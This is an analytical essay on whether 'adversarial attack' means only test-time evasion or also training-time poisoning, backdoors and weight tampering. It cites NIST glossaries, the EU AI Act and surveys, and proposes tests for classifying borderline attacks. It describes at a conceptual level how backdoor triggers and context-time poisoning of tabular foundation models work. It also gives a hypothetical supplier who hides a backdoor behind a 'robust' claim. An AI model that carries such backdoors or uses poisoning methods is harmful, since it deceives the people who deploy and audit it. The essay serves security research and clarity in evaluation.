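Before the papers on image classifiers, researchers used "adversarial" for attacks at both training and test time. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi and colleagues, and *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, were about evasion, while Biggio, Nelson and Laskov wrote about "adversarial data manipulation" in their 2012 paper on poisoning.

After Szegedy and colleagues coined "adversarial examples", other researchers published many methods for making them, and "adversarial attack" probably acquired its narrow sense as a name for these methods. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a paper about a software library, uses the term in roughly this way. It describes "more advanced adversarial attacks" as a result of early work on evasion, then introduces poisoning as "another threat". However, it still uses "adversarial machine learning" broadly,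 saying that the field aims to protect models during training.

Biggio and Roli come closest to openly arguing about terminology when they object to dating adversarial machine learning from 2014. They point out that a major conference held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and that researchers had studied attacks on training since at least 2006. But their complaint is about the age of the field and the neglect of earlier work, not the phrase "adversarial attack". They also use the term "adversarial examples" inconsistently. In their abstract, they apply it to perturbations made "either at training or at test time", but in their introduction they limit it to inputs that mislead a model at test time.

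The older history is still not fully accepted. IEEE, an engineering association, includes poisoning in its overview of adversarial machine learning but calls Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 result the central observation behind the field.

### NIST's definitions

NIST has moved towards defining "attack" broadly and "adversarial example" narrowly. Its first attempt was a 2019 draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The draft treats "poisoning" and "causative attack" as synonyms, and uses "exploratory" for attacks on trained models. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately harmful perturbation that makes a trained model answer incorrectly. But in a passage on cleaning training data, it also uses "adversarial examples" for the poisoned items that a defender should remove. NIST withdrew the draft in March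 2023 when it published a replacement.

The current glossary, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave "at deployment time", and no longer requires the perturbation to be small. It defines poisoning attacks as "adversarial attacks in which an adversary interferes with a model" during training. The glossary has no entry for "adversarial attack", but its definition of poisoning makes sense only if the term includes training-time manipulation.

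This is the clearest official support for the broad sense. It doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, since NIST describes its guidance as voluntary.

### Surveys and recent papers

Surveys commonly count training-time manipulation as an adversarial attack. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to break a model's performance with fake training or test examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) says that adversarial attacks occur in both the training and inference phases, but uses "adversarial examples" only for inputs that evade a model.

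Other papers use the narrow sense. For example, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) compares "adversarial attack methods" with "data poisoning methods" and says their objectives differ fundamentally.

*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in both senses. Its abstract lists backdoor attacks, weight attacks and adversarial attacks as three separate kinds, with adversarial attacks occurring at inference. A footnote in the introduction then uses "adversarial attacks" for all three and "adversarial examples" for the inference-time kind. Someone who reads only the abstract will therefore learn a narrower definition than the one used in the rest of the survey.

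### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the narrow sense in Recital 76, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. The recital gives data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack on training data, and "adversarial attacks or membership inference" as examples of cyberattacks on trained models. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Because the recital gives examples rather than definitions, it doesn't strictly rule out the broad sense.

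Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that recitals are also not strictly binding. The binding rule for high-risk systems, such as those that judge people's creditworthiness, is Article 15(5). They say it names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, model evasion and confidentiality attacks. Providers must therefore address poisoning where appropriate, however they define "adversarial attack".

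Nolte and colleagues use "adversarial attack" in both senses. They define adversarial robustness as resistance to evasion, then say that "in a broader sense" it covers resistance to other adversarial attacks, including attacks on the training data. But in the next paragraph they list "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" as if the two were different.

### The case for the narrow sense

A full argument for the narrow sense would have three premises:

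- The phrase "adversarial attack" grew out of work on perturbed inputs.
- Evasion and poisoning require different access, mathematics and defences.
- A technical term should group things that have these in common.

The phrase "adversarial attack" probably did first refer to attacks on trained models, but researchers had already used "adversarial" for attacks on training. The phrase's origin also doesn't determine what it means now, and many papers use it for attacks both during and after training.

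Evasion and poisoning usually require different access. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign usually can't change the classifier's training data, and a retailer who poisons a spam filter can't edit a competitor's emails. But if a filter learns from the messages it receives, a spammer can both poison and evade it by sending email. Access also varies widely within evasion, from white-box to label-only attacks, yet people who use the narrow sense call them all adversarial.

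The evidence on whether poisoning and evasion are mathematically alike is mixed. Only poisoning has to anticipate the effect of training. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* tests whether this matters for models that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive in use. Poisons made with existing evasion methods, including two elaborate ones, did less damage to other users' results than purpose-built poisons did. Fowl and colleagues' PGD poisons were very effective, but their attacker had a much easier task because it could alter the whole training set.

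Wu and colleagues go further and put all the attacks into one formula. In this report's notation, the attacker does the following:

choose the altered input x′ and the altered parameters θ′ to minimise S + C + I

S is small when the changes are hard to notice, C is small when the model still labels ordinary inputs correctly, and I is small when the model gives the altered input the attacker's chosen label. The problem is evasion if the attacker can change only the input, and it can describe a backdoor if the attacker can also change the parameters.

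The formula shows that the problems have a similar structure, but its terms are so general that they would fit almost any hidden error. They also fit some poisoning attacks poorly. Fowl and colleagues, for example, wanted the new network to mislabel ordinary images, whereas C rewards correct labels on them. The formula is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are the same kind.

The best argument for the narrow sense is that poisoning and evasion generally call for different defences. Tabassi and colleagues recommend countering poisoning by removing suspicious training data or limiting its influence with statistical methods, and countering evasion with methods such as adversarial training. The defences do overlap to some extent. Barreno and colleagues suggested randomisation against both causative and exploratory attacks, and adversarial training undid most of the damage from Fowl and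 colleagues' poisons. But protecting a model against small perturbations gives a developer no reason to assume that it is free of backdoors.

The weakest premise is that a technical term must group attacks by access, mathematics and defences. A strict version of this rule would split up evasion too, since a wig and a PGD perturbation have little in common in any of these respects. People need general terms as well as specific ones. "Evasion attack" already names the specific kind, so using "adversarial attack" only for evasion gives that kind a second name and leaves the whole group without one. Evasion and poisoning differ enough to justify separate words, but "adversarial attack" doesn't have to be one of them.

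### The case for the broad sense

The argument for the broad sense also has three premises:

- "Adversarial" refers to an opponent, not to a stage.
- The field included attacks on training before the image-classifier papers.
- Security must cover the whole life of a model.

The literal meaning of "adversarial" favours the broad sense, but phrases often mean something more specific than their parts. "Adversarial training", for example, is a defence, not training by an enemy. The broad sense also makes "adversarial" redundant, because every attack has an attacker, so a reader may reasonably assume that the word narrows the meaning of "attack".

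The best reply is that "adversarial" distinguishes attacks on machine learning from other attacks on computers, such as stealing a password. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems, which data poisoning does.

The historical premise is well supported for the name of the field but less so for the phrase "adversarial attack", because Barreno and Huang and their colleagues usually wrote just "attack" or "causative attack". The older field also covered more than wrong labels. Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to learn confidential information. If this history determines how the term is used, an attack can be adversarial even if the model makes no mistakes.

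Models need protection during both training and deployment, which is a good reason to test for every kind of attack. It is not a good reason to use one name for all of them, which can make a test that covers only some kinds look complete.

On balance, the broad sense of "adversarial attack" is better, mainly because evasion already has a name and researchers also need a term that covers both evasion and training-time manipulation. But the narrow sense is too common to call a mistake, and readers can't assume that a writer means the broad one.

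### Classifying borderline attacks

We can classify borderline cases by asking whether the same input would fool a cleanly trained model. If it would, the attacker has exploited a weakness left by ordinary training, and otherwise the attacker has probably created the weakness. The table applies this test to the attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Input that the model gets wrong | Would it fool a cleanly trained model? | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
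|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input | A changed image | Yes | Included | Included |
| Backdoor | The training data and a later input | An image with the trigger | Usually not | Disputed | Included |
| Evasion perturbations used as poison | The training data | An ordinary image | Usually not | Excluded | Included |
| Altered weights, no trigger | The stored parameters | An ordinary image | Usually not | Excluded | Included |

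Backdoors are hard to classify under the narrow sense because the attacker also changes an input at inference time. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, says backdoors differ from other poisoning attacks because they also require changes to test data. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on detecting network intrusions, describes backdoors as a combination of evasion and poisoning.

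Testing a backdoor's trigger on a clean model shows how much the trigger does by itself. In Gu and colleagues' test on Swedish road signs, adding the trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the backdoored network but by only 2.5 points in the clean one. Most of the effect therefore came from tampering with the training, so it makes sense to class a backdoor as a training-time attack that also needs an input containing the trigger at inference time.

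When evasion perturbations are used as poison, the answer depends on whether the question is about the altered training images or the ordinary images the network sees later. The training images would fool a cleanly trained network, since Fowl and colleagues made them by attacking one. But the attacker wants the newly trained network to make mistakes on ordinary images, which a clean network would mostly label correctly. The same file can therefore be an adversarial example for one network and poison for another, depending on how people use it.

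A single input can both evade a system and poison its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes malicious network traffic that evades a classifier, which then learns to treat that traffic as legitimate, making similar attacks harder to detect. The survey treats evasion as the main goal because the poisoning usually works only if the evasion does.

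Attacks that alter a model's weights don't fit either of the usual categories, because the attacker may leave both the training data and the inputs alone. Wu and colleagues give weight attacks their own category. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks through control of the parameters, but their glossary places all poisoning in the training stage, which leaves no obvious place for flipping bits in memory after the model is in use. Nolte and colleagues, by contrast, say that model poisoning manipulates the trained model. *Security Matters* (2018) calls retraining a finished model to add a hidden trigger a causative attack.

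The broad sense can include all of these. Rakin and colleagues' attack exploited what the network had learned, because it used the gradient of the loss to choose which bits to flip. This is a reply to the possible objection that flipping bits can break any program and so need not exploit anything about learning.

### Poisoning at inference time

Some newer models make it harder to separate training-time attacks from test-time ones. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify rows of a table. Users give the model labelled rows along with a new one, and the model infers the new row's label from these examples without changing its parameters. An attacker can mislabel some of the examples or add a trigger to them. When the new row contains the same trigger, the model may give it the attacker's label.

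*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* calls this "context-time" poisoning. It happens at inference time, so a narrow definition of "adversarial attack" based only on stage would include it. But the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model generalises, as in ordinary poisoning. The question about a cleanly trained model doesn't settle the classification either, because the model's training was clean.

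It is more useful to ask whether the same input would fool the model without the attacker's other changes. Answering this means giving the table model the same new row with clean examples, restoring the original weights if they were altered, or retraining without the poison if the training data was poisoned. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites an earlier observation that the usual division between training and test time is heavily biased towards supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

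Even the revised question is better for classifying known attacks than for detecting unknown ones. An investigator may have no clean copy of the model, and another cleanly trained model is an unreliable substitute. Nakkiran's adversarial examples hardly transferred from the network they were made to fool to a newly trained one, though nobody had tampered with either. So an input that fools only one model does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

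### What "robust to adversarial attacks" can hide

The ambiguity matters most when someone says that a model is safe. The full title of *Divided We Fall* (2025) describes a defence against "adversarial attacks". The paper includes evasion, poisoning, backdoor and physical-layer attacks under that term, but tests the defence only against evasion. It states this limit openly, but anyone who reads only the title and the definition will expect more than the experiments show.

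A buyer could make a more serious mistake. Suppose a supplier plants a backdoor in a road-sign classifier, with a yellow square as the trigger, and also trains it to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The supplier reports that the model is "robust to adversarial attacks". This could fairly summarize a test against small perturbations, but that test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because adding a yellow square usually changes some pixels by far more than 8/255. A buyer who understood the phrase in the broad sense would think someone had checked for tampering.

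"Robustness" is also ambiguous. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for resistance to unintentional errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. What machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness therefore mostly falls under cybersecurity in the Act. A company that reports good "robustness" results to a regulator should say which meaning it intends.

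Papers can avoid this ambiguity by stating their threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, wants and can change. According to IEEE's overview, robustness claims without one "cannot be meaningfully interpreted". Jung and Szyller, for example, describe an attacker who works at inference time, knows the model's parameters and defences, and may change an input only within a stated budget. The attacker cannot change the training data, the training procedure or the learned parameters. Readers can therefore see that a good result would not show robustness to poisoning or backdoors, however they understand "adversarial attack".

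### A broad "attack" with a narrow "example"

As a compromise, NIST's glossary and Wu and colleagues' footnote use "adversarial attack" for attacks at every stage and "adversarial example" only for evasion. This gives the whole group a name and keeps "adversarial example", the best-known term, close to the meaning Szegedy and colleagues gave it. It also matches much of the existing literature.

But not everyone follows this compromise. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an adversarial example as the object used to carry out an adversarial attack, such as a modified malicious program that evades detection or a tampered item hidden in the training data. Once "adversarial attack" has a broad meaning, it is natural to broaden "adversarial example" too, because people expect adversarial attacks to use adversarial examples,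 and under the compromise some don't.

NIST's definition also covers some cases that the compromise should exclude. A stop sign with a yellow note on it is a modified test input that a model with the right backdoor misclassifies at deployment time. Under the glossary's definition, it is an adversarial example, even though it would cause few problems for a model without the backdoor. Requiring the input to fool the model without any other tampering by the attacker would exclude such cases.

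Even with that condition, the compromise helps writers more than readers, because a reader can't tell whether an author has adopted it. Wu and colleagues' index terms suggest naming the stage as a precaution, as in "training-time adversarial attack". But poisoned examples in a table model show that the stage alone isn't always enough. It is safer to say what the attacker changes: the input, the training data, the parameters or the examples supplied with the input.
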